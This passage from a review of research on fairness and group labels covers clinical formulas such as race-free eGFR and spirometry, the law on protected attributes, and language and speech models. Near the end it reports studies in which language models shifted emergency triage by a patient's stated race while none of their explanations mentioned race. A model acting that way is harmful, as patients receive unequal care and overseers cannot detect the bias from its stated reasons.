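| Dutch census | 5 | 31 | 3 | 0.90 → 0.71 |
| Communities and crime | 20 | 28 | 28 | 0.85 → 0.67 |
| Credit default, Taiwan | 8 | 14 | 1 | 0.75 → 0.68 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 15 | 11 | 4 | 0.71 → 0.64 |
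| Fluid in the lungs, X-ray | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.84 → 0.83 |
| Enlarged heart, X-ray | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0.85 → 0.84 |

Trying to remove all group information widened the gap in four of the five tabular datasets and narrowed it in both X-ray tasks. The X-ray results fit Yang and colleagues' finding, but calibration became less equal between men and women. The average prediction missed the true rate by different amounts for the two groups, and that difference grew from 1 point to 10 for fluid in the lungs and from 1 to 7 for an enlarged heart. No method removed the information completely. After the strongest treatment, a second model could still recover sex from the X-ray models with an AUROC above 0.6.

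Removal within each outcome worked better almost everywhere, and the AUROC stayed within 0.03 of ordinary training. (The exception, communities and crime, had fewer than 80 cases in one group.) It may also transfer better. Parikh and colleagues show that its equal error rates, unlike equal flagging rates, hold when a disease becomes more or less common, as long as the disease looks the same as before. But making the groups alike can hide real differences, such as more severe illness among the sick patients in one group.

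Neither Jones and colleagues nor Parikh and colleagues repeated the test of choosing a model by how little it reveals about the group and then moving it to a new hospital. Sutariya and Petersen came closer by comparing four ways of preparing chest X-rays. On images from a second hospital, blacking out everything except the lungs left the least information about race (AUROC 0.57, compared with 0.62 for untreated images). But the average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups was no smaller (0.079 compared with 0.078). Cropping the image around the lungs left slightly more information about race but produced the smallest difference, 0.068. Four methods are too few to refute the pattern, but they show that revealing less about the group does not guarantee a smaller gap.

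### What the law allows

American law comes close to requiring employers to make hiring decisions without the group label. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits disparate treatment, which, as Lipton and colleagues summarise it, covers both explicit use of a protected trait and deliberate discrimination through proxies, such as literacy tests for voters. It also prohibits disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group without justification. Since 1991, the Act has also barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. For these tests, employers therefore cannot use the separate cut-offs that performed best in Lipton and colleagues' comparison.

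The position on hidden-label training is less clear. Its defenders say it avoids disparate treatment because the model never receives the label. Lipton and colleagues reply that a model that rebuilds the label from proxies should be no less suspect than one that takes it as an input. Employers may test their results by group, and can hardly check for disparate impact otherwise.

US credit law goes further and restricts the collection of group labels. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders from asking for an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, or considering these traits in any aspect of a credit decision. Wang and colleagues note that lenders must therefore be fair without the data needed to check whether they are. The regulation makes exceptions for monitoring home loans and for voluntary self-tests. A statistically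 sound credit score may, however, include age, as long as it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of "special categories" of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. They may process special-category data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems, so the rules in force may have changed.

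| | Input at prediction | Training | Separate cut-offs | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US employment tests (race, sex) | Generally no | Disputed | No | Yes |
| US credit (race, sex) | No | Doubtful | No | Mainly home loans and self-tests |
| Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act (race, religion, health) | Apparently not covered | Yes, to correct bias | Apparently not covered | Yes, to detect bias |

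The two "apparently not covered" entries follow from the duty to delete. A model that uses each person's race for every prediction would still require the data after the developer had corrected the bias, so continuing to collect it would need another legal basis, such as the person's explicit consent.

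## What happened when race was taken out of clinical formulas?

For decades, American doctors entered a patient's race into formulas for kidney function, lung function and other measures of health. Many of these formulas now have a version without race, and researchers have run both versions on the same patients. No other field offers as large a real-world comparison of prediction with and without group labels.

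The removal of race from clinical formulas is well under way but incomplete. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from a health policy research group, reports that more and more hospitals, other medical institutions and specialist fields are turning away from tools that take race into account. Axios' *Philadelphia hospitals drop race-based algorithms* (2024) reports that hospitals in Philadelphia removed race from several tools, including ones for kidney disease, lung disease and childbirth. But *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) notes that health systems have adopted the race-free kidney formula unevenly. Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion article, adds that some clinicians still treat high blood pressure differently in Black patients, although the guidelines dropped that advice in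 2025. Race-based guidelines for heart failure remain.

### Kidney function

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, so a higher number is healthier. Measuring it requires injecting a substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, so doctors usually estimate it from the level of creatinine in the blood. This estimate is called eGFR.

In the studies behind the older formulas, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. Without an adjustment, the formulas would have underestimated their kidney function. The developers therefore multiplied Black patients' results, by 1.18 in a 1999 formula and by about 1.16 in its 2009 successor. They justified the first multiplier by saying that Black people have more muscle on average. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) call this claim a misconception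 without evidence in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*.

A new formula in 2021 left race out. For a man whose creatinine level c is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the two versions are:

2009: eGFR = 141 × (c / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age (× 1.159 if Black)

2021: eGFR = 142 × (c / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7, the 2009 formula gives an eGFR of 20.7 if he is Black and 17.9 if he is not. The 2021 formula gives 19.1 either way. Patients who are not yet on dialysis start to earn waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20, so under the 2009 formula, only a Black man with this creatinine level would have had to wait for his kidneys to get worse before earning time.

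The developers refitted the whole formula without race rather than just deleting the multiplier, so the other numbers changed too. They then compared several options with measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. In the table, a positive error means the estimate is too high and the kidneys look healthier than they are. Errors are medians, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. Cystatin C is another substance that the kidneys clear from the blood.

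| | Error, Black | Error, others | Within 30% of measured GFR, Black | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Creatinine, multiplier deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| Creatinine, refitted without race (2021) | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Cystatin C, without race | +0.1 | −0.7 | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, without race (2021) | −0.1 | +2.9 | 90.5% | 90.8% |

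Removing race from the creatinine formula reversed the gap in median error between Black patients and other patients and more than doubled its size. Relative to other patients', Black patients' kidney function was overestimated by about 3 units under the old formula and is underestimated by almost 8 under the new one. Deleting the race multiplier from the old formula gives a gap of the same size, but nearly all the error falls on Black patients, whereas refitting the formula without race divides the error between the groups. A prediction that ignores group should divide the error this way, because it averages what is right for each group. When the developers varied the share of Black participants in the fitting data, each group's error changed but the gap between the groups did not.

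The other measure, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value, leads to a different conclusion. The gap shrank from 4.4 points in favour of other patients to 0.7 points in favour of Black patients. Most of the change came from lower accuracy for other patients, whose share fell by 3.0 points. The share for Black patients rose by only 2.1 points, which could be chance. A 30% margin is also wide enough that a systematic shift of a few units can go undetected.

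Whether the new errors help or harm Black patients depends on what doctors do with the result. The developers estimated that switching from the 2009 to the 2021 creatinine formula would raise the share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3%, and lower it among other adults from 11.7% to 10.3%. About 0.6 million more Black adults would have a diagnosis, and 3.2 million fewer other adults would. An earlier diagnosis can bring earlier treatment, but doctors avoid some drugs when a patient's eGFR is low, so an estimate that is too low can also keep a patient from getting a useful treatment.

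Adding cystatin C avoids most of this trade-off. The formula that combines it with creatinine has a gap of 3 units without using race, about the same as the old formula had with race, and is more accurate in both groups. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reviews 12 studies. Formulas based on cystatin C alone had an average error of 0.5 units or less in both groups. Errors of creatinine formulas for Black participants ranged from 9 units too high to 12 units too low, depending on the formula and the study.

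Newer data from England show a similar pattern. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* reports that the 2021 creatinine formula was less accurate in Black than in White patients with moderate kidney disease, but found no evidence of such a difference for any formula that included cystatin C.

### Giving back waiting time

The US transplant network banned race-based eGFR formulas in July 2022, and since January 2023 it has also corrected their past effects. SRTR (2024), the national registry of transplant recipients, summarises the rules. If a Black candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or below without it, the hospital submits the old test result and the network backdates the candidate's waiting time to the date of that test. Hospitals therefore still need to know which candidates are Black to correct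 the harm, even though the formula no longer uses race.

HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) describes a study by Khazanchi and colleagues of the policy's effect, based on records of 181,314 candidates. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. When the policy began, the transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and did not change significantly among other candidates. Both rates then declined slowly in parallel.

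A general increase in transplants probably doesn't explain the rise, because it appeared only among Black candidates. Surprisingly, nobody else seems to have lost out, even though kidneys are scarce. With a fixed supply, 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings for Black candidates, who made up 31% of the total, would mean about 2.4 fewer per 1,000 for everyone else. The estimate for everyone else was 0.6 more. The supply of kidneys may have grown, or the loss may have been too small to detect. The study measures the effect of returning lost time, a one-off correction, rather than how the new formula affects people who develop kidney disease from now on.

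Many candidates could not document the waiting time they had lost. At one Chicago transplant centre, Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients gained waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years and a maximum of 21. Another 104 gained none because the centre could not find old laboratory results that qualified. Most of the rest had left the list, died or already received a kidney. Nationally, about 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year, according to the University of Colorado Anschutz Medical Campus.

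### Lung function

In spirometry, a lung function test, a patient blows as hard as possible into a device that records how much air comes out. Doctors compare the result with the normal value for someone of the same age, sex and height. Older equations for calculating the normal value also used race, on the assumption that normal lung function differs between racial groups. Harvard Medical School's *New analysis estimates the effects of race-neutral lung function testing* quotes Raj Manrai, a researcher there, as saying that using race this way can obscure how severe a patient's disease is.

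Suppose, with invented numbers, that two patients both blow out 3.0 litres, and a doctor suspects disease in anyone below 80% of normal. If the equation sets normal at 4.0 litres for the White patient and 3.5 for the Black patient, they score 75% and 86%, so only the White patient gets further tests. In 2022, the developers of the standard equations introduced a race-neutral set, which gives both patients the same normal value.

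Race had a different role in the lung function equations because no measurement can establish what a person's lung function ought to be, whereas a kidney estimate can be checked against measured GFR. If one group has lower average lung function partly because its members breathe more polluted air, an equation that compares them with one another treats the damage as normal. If the difference is harmless, an equation that ignores the difference will label healthy people as impaired.

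One partial test of the equations is how well they predict later health. Diao and colleagues (2024) compared the two sets using data on 369,077 people, and according to Physician's Weekly, both predicted respiratory outcomes about equally well. Race therefore seems to have added little to predicting who would become ill. But removing it changes who counts as impaired, and so who qualifies for jobs and benefits. The projections below come from summaries of the study by epocrates, a medical reference service, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2024), a trade magazine.

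| Projected change under race-neutral equations | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Impairment not caused by blocked airways | 141% more diagnoses | 69% fewer diagnoses |
| Eligibility for firefighting jobs | 754,000 fewer people | 1.27 million more people |
| Annual disability payments to veterans | $1.1 billion more | $0.5 billion less |

The same change would give Black veterans more money and disqualify many Black applicants from firefighting. Neither version is better for one group in every use, because a low result can qualify a person for benefits but exclude them from jobs. These projections assume that employers and agencies keep their current cut-offs. An employer could reconsider its cut-off if the new equations exclude people who can do the work safely.

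### A tool in which race made little difference

IgA nephropathy is a disease in which antibodies build up in the kidneys and damage them. An international tool predicts whether a patient will lose half of their kidney function or reach kidney failure, and it has versions with and without race. *External validation of the international IgA nephropathy prediction tool* (Phongphithakchai, Thongrueang and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 133 Thai patients, 45 of whom reached that outcome. The study used the C-statistic, the chance that, of two patients, the one who reaches the outcome sooner had the higher predicted risk.

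The C-statistic was 0.753 with race and 0.754 without it, and the 95% confidence intervals ran from just under 0.7 to 0.82. This is weak evidence that race is useless in the tool. The version with race adds the same amount to the score of everyone in a racial category, so it cannot change how patients within that category are ranked. If nearly all patients belong to one category, the C-statistic would barely change even if the adjustment were badly wrong. The error would appear in calibration instead, which 133 patients are too few to measure precisely.

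A larger Indian study found such an error. In *The International IgA Nephropathy Network Prediction Tool Underestimates Disease Progression*, Bagchi, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested both versions on 316 patients. Each had a C-statistic of 0.845, but both underestimated how fast the disease would progress, and the version with race underestimated it more. That version's race categories are White, Chinese, Japanese and "Other", so the researchers had to enter every patient as "Other". The data used to build the tool included no Indian patients, so the race adjustment was estimated from different people and made predictions for the Indian patients worse.

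Results elsewhere are mixed. Bagchi and colleagues cite one Chinese study in which the version with race sorted patients into risk levels better than the version without it. They also cite a study of mostly Chinese patients in which the version with race overestimated risk and the version without it was well calibrated.

### When removing race hides risk

For some cancer predictions, leaving race out made the results worse for minority patients. Khor and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, followed 4,230 patients in southern California after treatment for bowel cancer. They built models with and without race and ethnicity to predict whether the cancer would return, and counted how often each model gave a low risk to a patient whose cancer returned.

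| | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic patients | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| White patients | 3.1% | 7.9% |

Adding race cut the gap in missed recurrences between Hispanic and White patients from 8.9 percentage points to 1.3, and it improved calibration. But only 2.8 points of the narrowing came from finding more recurrences among Hispanic patients. The other 4.8 came from missing more among White patients. The confidence intervals are also wide. Without race in the model, the miss rate for Hispanic patients could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%. Models with separate weights for each group did no better, probably because the groups were too small.

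The effect on Hispanic patients was the opposite of the effect in the Boston emergency department, where adding race made a model miss more Hispanic patients' admissions. A label can raise or lower a group's scores, so nobody can tell in advance whether removing it will protect that group.

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) gives one reason why a model might need race even if race has no effect on the disease. Doctors ask whether a patient's close relatives had bowel cancer, because a family history raises the patient's own risk. If the answers are less reliable for Black patients, for example because their relatives' cancers went undiagnosed, then "no family history" is weaker evidence of low risk for them than for other patients.

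In a hypothetical group of 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients, 200 patients of each race have a close relative who had the cancer and a 10% risk of getting it themselves. The other 800 of each race have a 2% risk. Race itself does not affect risk. The records list every affected relative of the White patients but miss half of those of the Black patients.

| | White, history recorded | White, none recorded | Black, history recorded | Black, none recorded |
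|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Future cancers | 20 | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Actual risk | 10% | 2.0% | 10% | 2.9% |
| Risk from a group-blind model | 10% | 2.5% | 10% | 2.5% |

The 900 Black patients with no recorded history include 100 who do have an affected relative, and these raise the group's average risk to 2.9%. A group-blind model assigns the same 2.5% risk to everyone with no recorded history, which is too high for the White patients and too low for the Black patients. If the cut-off for screening is 2.7%, none of them qualify. With a group-aware model, the 900 Black patients qualify, and screening could find their 26 cancers early.

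The correction is crude because 800 of those 900 people have a true risk of only 2% and would be no more likely to benefit than the White patients who stay at home. A complete family history would instead identify the 100 people with a 10% risk.

Zink and colleagues tested the idea on 77,836 adults in the southern United States. Family history predicted bowel cancer better for White than for Black participants. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race significantly improved the model's ranking of Black participants and increased their share of the high-risk group, which could give more of them access to screening. But adding race would correct an underestimate whatever its cause, so family history may not explain all of the improvement.

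A smaller study from Cleveland fits the same explanation. In *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) predicted which of 2,393 people would have bowel cancer or advanced precancerous growths at screening. They built a separate model for each group. Family history in close relatives was a useful predictor for White participants, but their selection method dropped it for Black participants. There were only 79 cases among Black participants, so this difference could be due to chance.

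Their results also suggest that adding race as a single term may not be enough. The model for everyone included such a term, but its predicted risks fitted Black participants poorly. A separate model for Black participants fitted them well, but the researchers tested each model on the same people they had used to build it, which overstates how well a model built for a small group fits.

### Measuring what race stands for

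People who want race removed argue that it is a poor substitute for the causes of disease. Scott, Terry and Gu (2026) say in *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study* that models often use race in place of unmeasured social conditions, as if these affected every member of a group equally. They warn that this can reinforce the false idea that racial groups differ by nature. The categories also leave people out. Axios reported that before the Philadelphia hospitals dropped race, one of the tools could give multiracial patients unclear guidance or no result.

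Opponents of removing race agree that it is a substitute for other factors, but argue that doctors should keep using it until they have something better. The cancer studies and the diabetes study by Coots and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise. In the diabetes study, measurements such as waist size and income could not replace race.

Both positions favour measuring the cause, so they conflict less than they seem to. They disagree about what to do until it is measured. Hospitals can already measure cystatin C to estimate kidney function, and with that test, dropping race loses little accuracy. But many hospitals still rely on creatinine alone, and dropping race from a creatinine-only formula moves the error from one group to another.

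Replacing race with social measurements has not yet worked as well. In a breast cancer study using data on 46,427 women, Scott and colleagues replaced race and ethnicity with the deprivation of each woman's neighbourhood and her answers about its safety, social ties and suitability for exercise. They conclude that such measures may be able to replace race without reducing performance.

Their evidence for this is thin. Replacing race changed the AUROC by 0.06. The models' AUROCs were only 0.54 to 0.62, and guessing would give 0.5, so that change is at least half of the models' advantage over guessing. About two thirds of the women also had not answered the questions about their neighbourhood, and the researchers filled in the missing answers statistically. In the Cleveland study, neighbourhood deprivation clearly improved predictions for White participants but added little for Black ones.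 A measure of social conditions may therefore need testing in each group before it replaces race.

### Rating dialysis centres

Race can also be used in formulas that rate hospitals and clinics rather than patients. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people and people with kidney failure, rates dialysis centres on how many of their patients die. Some centres treat sicker patients, so a fair rating has to compare the deaths at a centre with the number expected among similar patients. The calculation of expected deaths has included race and ethnicity, but it is not used to diagnose or treat patients.

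In July 2025, Medicare's administrators stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms, including the one that staff complete when a patient starts treatment for kidney failure. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes how researchers examined what this could do to dialysis centres' ratings. They recalculated the ratings of 6,895 centres without race and ethnicity, using records from 2017 to 2020. Among the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients, 27% moved into a better category. Almost 22% of the centres serving the most disadvantaged patients also moved into a better category, while about 15% of centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse one.

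The direction implies that the old calculation predicted fewer deaths among Black patients than among otherwise similar patients. Suppose a centre with many Black patients has 18 deaths in a year. If the formula with race predicts 16, the centre has 13% more deaths than predicted and looks poor. If the formula without race predicts 19, the same centre, providing the same care, has 5% fewer deaths than predicted and looks good.

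When race was removed from the formula, the gap in ratings between centres serving more and less disadvantaged patients nearly disappeared. The simulation can't show whether the new ratings are fairer, because it has no independent measure of the quality of care. If Black patients on dialysis tend to live longer for reasons unrelated to their centre, the new ratings credit centres for that longer survival and can hide poor care. But the old formula may have predicted too few deaths among these patients, in which case it penalised centres for the patients they served.

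Medicare has not said how it will calculate future ratings. Kalli Koukounas Green, who led the study, warns that patients may choose a centre for its improved rating without knowing that only the formula has changed. Unlike the hospitals that removed race from the kidney formula, Medicare has stopped recording race on these forms. This will make it harder to check whether a centre's Black and White patients fare equally well.

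## What happens when a language or speech model is told the group?

A clinical formula that includes sex has a coefficient for it, which its developers estimated for one task and anyone can read. A language model has no such coefficient, so if a doctor types "a 47-year-old Black male" into a prompt, the effect of the word "Black" depends on what the model learned in training and can change from one question to the next. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports tests in which one line of the prompt described the user. A small Gemma-2 model gave higher expertise scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users. A larger model from the same family gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users.

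Developers can also give these models group information by tagging training examples with context labels, such as dialect or accent, or by supplying the conversation around a message. Whether this helps depends on whether the information changes the right answer and whether the model uses it correctly.

### Toxic language and who is speaking

Online platforms use toxicity detectors to find abusive posts. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that detectors trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The detectors had learned this bias from human ratings. When the researchers told annotators a tweet's dialect, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

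The label helped there by correcting the recorded outcome before any model learned from it. Giving the dialect label to the model instead could do harm, because the model might reproduce any rating mistakes more faithfully. Not every annotator will respond to the label in the same way, either. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes later work in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

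Researchers have trained models with dialect labels in two opposite ways. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), which cites false positive rates as high as 46% for African American English, trains a detector to discard signs of dialect. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (2024) trains a model to recognise the dialect as an extra task. The extra task improved detection of offensive and otherwise biased posts in most cases, but overall detection scores do not show whether the gap between dialects narrowed. The dialect labels are usually guesses. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), for example, takes them from a model that estimates the probability that a tweet belongs to each of four dialects.

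The speaker's identity matters most for reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves without hostility. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues made 109 templates from tweets by non-binary users and inserted various slurs. Six gender-queer annotators judged 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author belonged to the targeted group, and 82.4% if not.

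Without being told who wrote the posts, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful posts by group members, but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful. If it had flagged every post, that share would have been 15.5%. A sentence saying that the author belonged to the group helped only a little. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised the share to 31% for GPT-3.5, and from 19% to 40% for Llama 2. These figures imply that the false positive rate fell from about 80% to just under 40% for GPT-3.5, and from about 70% to just over 20% for Llama 2. But both models also missed more harmful posts.

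For authors outside the group, the sentence alone raised sensitivity from 64% to 80% for GPT-3.5 and from 54% to 80% for Llama 2, but Mistral got worse. All three models are now old, and newer ones may use the author's identity better. But no simple rule about identity will be enough, because *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that the author's group membership mattered more for some reclaimed slurs than for others. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that adding more demographic attributes to a prompt can reduce a model's agreement with human ratings.

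Adding conversation context has had mixed results. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected 40,000 toxicity ratings of 6,800 posts from people in various identity groups, then used a language model to write conversations around the posts. Existing detectors did worse when the posts came with these conversations. Models the researchers trained on the new ratings outperformed OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.5% on data of the same kind.

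For spoken language, the recording provides context. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) compares a toxicity detector that uses audio with one that uses only a transcript. Audio helped reduce false positives on speech that mentions particular groups, especially in ambiguous cases, but the audio-based detector also missed more toxic speech. Its false positive rate was still higher for speech that mentioned Black people than for speech that mentioned no group.

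When writing text, a model can have the right dialect in its context and still not use it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models and found that they preferred to continue in standard American English even when the preceding text was in African American English. The most effective remedy was steering, which adds a fixed "dialect direction" to the model's internal activations while it runs. Steering improved the match with the dialect about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included prompting.

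### Accents in speech recognition

Researchers measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken.

Groups of speakers may have different error rates because they say different things. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) avoids this by using the Fair-Speech dataset, in which everyone reads the same sentences. The paper compares groups by dividing the highest error rate by the lowest.

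Training on a variety of accents helps most with those accents. *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a recogniser made of several specialised sub-networks. Compared with the previous best model, it lowered the word error rate by 18.4% on accents in the training data and by 5.9% on other accents. The ratio of the error rate on other accents to the rate on trained accents therefore grew by about 15% (0.941 / 0.816 ≈ 1.15). That ratio was already high in this field. On the same test, an established model called HuBERT had a word error rate of 3.87% on accents it had trained on and 9.49% on the rest.

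*Contrastive Regularization for Accent-Robust ASR* (2026) reports the same weakness in methods that adapt a recogniser to particular accents, which worked well on familiar accents but noticeably worse on new ones. Its own method uses no accent labels and trains the network to represent speech similarly whatever the accent. This lowered the word error rate on familiar accents from 10.47% to 9.14%, and the largest gains were on new accents. The methods it was compared with started from different recognisers, so accent labels may not explain the whole difference.

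Giving more weight to accents with high error rates can narrow the gaps between accents without closing them. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) covers 26 accents. Ordinary finetuning lowered errors but left several accents with high error rates. Group DRO and a second fairness method reduced the differences, but the smallest gap between the best and worst accents with either method was 28.5 percentage points. Combining the fairness methods worked better than using one alone.

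Steering may also help here. *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how each accent shifts a recogniser's internal activations, then corrected for the shift without retraining. Word error rates fell for all eight accents tested. A developer would presumably need to know or guess a new speaker's accent to use this method.

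### When the right answer depends on the group

A model can answer some questions correctly only if it treats groups differently. US law on compulsory military service, for example, has applied to men but not women. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, call the ability to recognise such differences "difference awareness". They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating all groups alike.

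Their own benchmark has eight tasks with 2,000 questions each. Four tasks concern facts, such as which employers may lawfully prefer members of one religion. The other four depend on values, such as whether one group needs extra help to enter an occupation. In each task, half of the questions require distinguishing between two groups and half require treating them the same.

Let A be the number of questions of the first kind on which the model picks the right group, and X the number of the second kind on which it wrongly picks either group. The two scores are

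difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + X).

If a model answers 600 questions of the first kind correctly and wrongly singles out a group on 200 of the second kind, it scores 60% and 75%. Random guessing would score about 33% on both measures.

Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 95% on two popular fairness tests but rarely exceeded 75% on either difference awareness or contextual awareness. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling a model to avoid bias lowered its difference awareness in nearly every case, even on factual questions. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't.

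The value-based scores need careful reading. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark many of the "right" answers in that task wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that users choose the tasks whose values they share.

### Missing knowledge or an easier rule?

Low scores could mean that models lack information about the relevant differences. In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed another explanation in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*. The task requires working out whether the group matters and what follows from that. They argue that models often replace this hard problem with the easier rule of treating everyone the same.

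To test this, they split the problem into two steps. The model first chooses between two principles, equal treatment and helping the least advantaged, and then answers the question. They tried this with ten models on the four value-based tasks. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6-Luna, one of the newest of the ten. Each arrow runs from the result for answering directly to the result for answering in two steps.

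| | Difference awareness | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when given the correct first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which assumption is more harmful? | 17.2% → 41.9% | 57.1% → 68.9% | 72.8% |
| Which phrase is more harmful? | 27.1% → 43.6% | 59.5% → 68.9% | 69.0% |
| Which group needs help to enter an occupation? | 76.8% → 89.7% | 60.4% → 51.9% | 85.9% |
| Who should avoid a cultural practice? | 39.8% → 55.8% | 67.9% → 60.5% | 82.3% |

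Difference awareness rose on every task, but accuracy fell on two of them. On the occupation task, GPT-5.6-Luna treated the groups equally in only 14% of the cases that called for it, down from 44%. Its accuracy was 51.9%, hardly better than the 50% it would have gotten by always recommending equal treatment. Across all ten models, the two steps raised accuracy in 27 of 40 combinations of model and task.

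Since the two steps add no facts about the groups, the accuracy gains suggest that the models already contained some information they weren't using. Zhang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of seven models. When six of them answered directly, the neurons associated with equal treatment were, in over 70% of cases, more active than those associated with recognising differences.

Other results fit the explanation less well. Giving GPT-5.6-Luna the wrong principle in the first step, instead of the right one, lowered accuracy only from 72.8% to 66.6% on the first task and from 69.0% to 68.4% on the second, so the improvement on those tasks can't come mainly from deciding correctly whether the group matters. The models also had to answer without any explanation, so the experiment does not show how they would do if they could reason first.

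The finding about instructions to avoid bias still holds for newer models. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna to reconsider its answers, its difference awareness on the occupation task fell from 76.8% to 24.8%, averaged over three versions of the request.

### When a label changes a decision it should not

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by changing its answer because of a group label that should make no difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes 5,400 comparisons in which researchers added a demographic description to a clinical question without changing the medical facts. The answer changed in 20.3% of them. The researchers could classify the direction of 68 changes by MedGemma, a medical model, and 47 of these were towards more aggressive care.

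Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, studied this in teams of language models. They took 120 real emergency cases and wrote versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. Five copies of a model each chose an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, then discussed the case over two rounds. A final step used their decisions to make the team's choice. The researchers tested five models with four communication patterns and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

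In all 20 combinations, the teams treated the Black version of a patient as more urgent on average than the White version. The average gap was small, at 0.02 to 0.07 of a level. In one typical combination, the team's decision differed between the two versions in 29 of 360 comparisons, and 23 of those favoured the Black version.

The researchers then tried three remedies. The table shows the gap as extra urgency levels given to the Black versions per 1,000 patients, averaged over the four communication patterns.

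| | No remedy | Final step told to ignore race | Race removed at the final step | Every step told to correct its bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 61 |
| Mistral | 42 | 53 | 42 | 65 |
| MedGemma | 47 | 42 | 46 | 74 |
| Phi-4 | 33 | 33 | 36 | 78 |
| Llama | 49 | 49 | 49 | 76 |

Removing race at the final step did not help because the urgency levels the team passed on already reflected race. Asking every copy to correct its bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. In a separate run that asked the models for reasons, none of the 1,983 explanations for differing decisions mentioned race, so the explanations did not help find the problem.

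The gap didn't show up in the models' average error either, which was nearly the same for the Black and White versions. That error was measured on 60 of the cases, using the urgency levels hospital staff had recorded. A hospital would have to run the same case under different labels to notice the gap.

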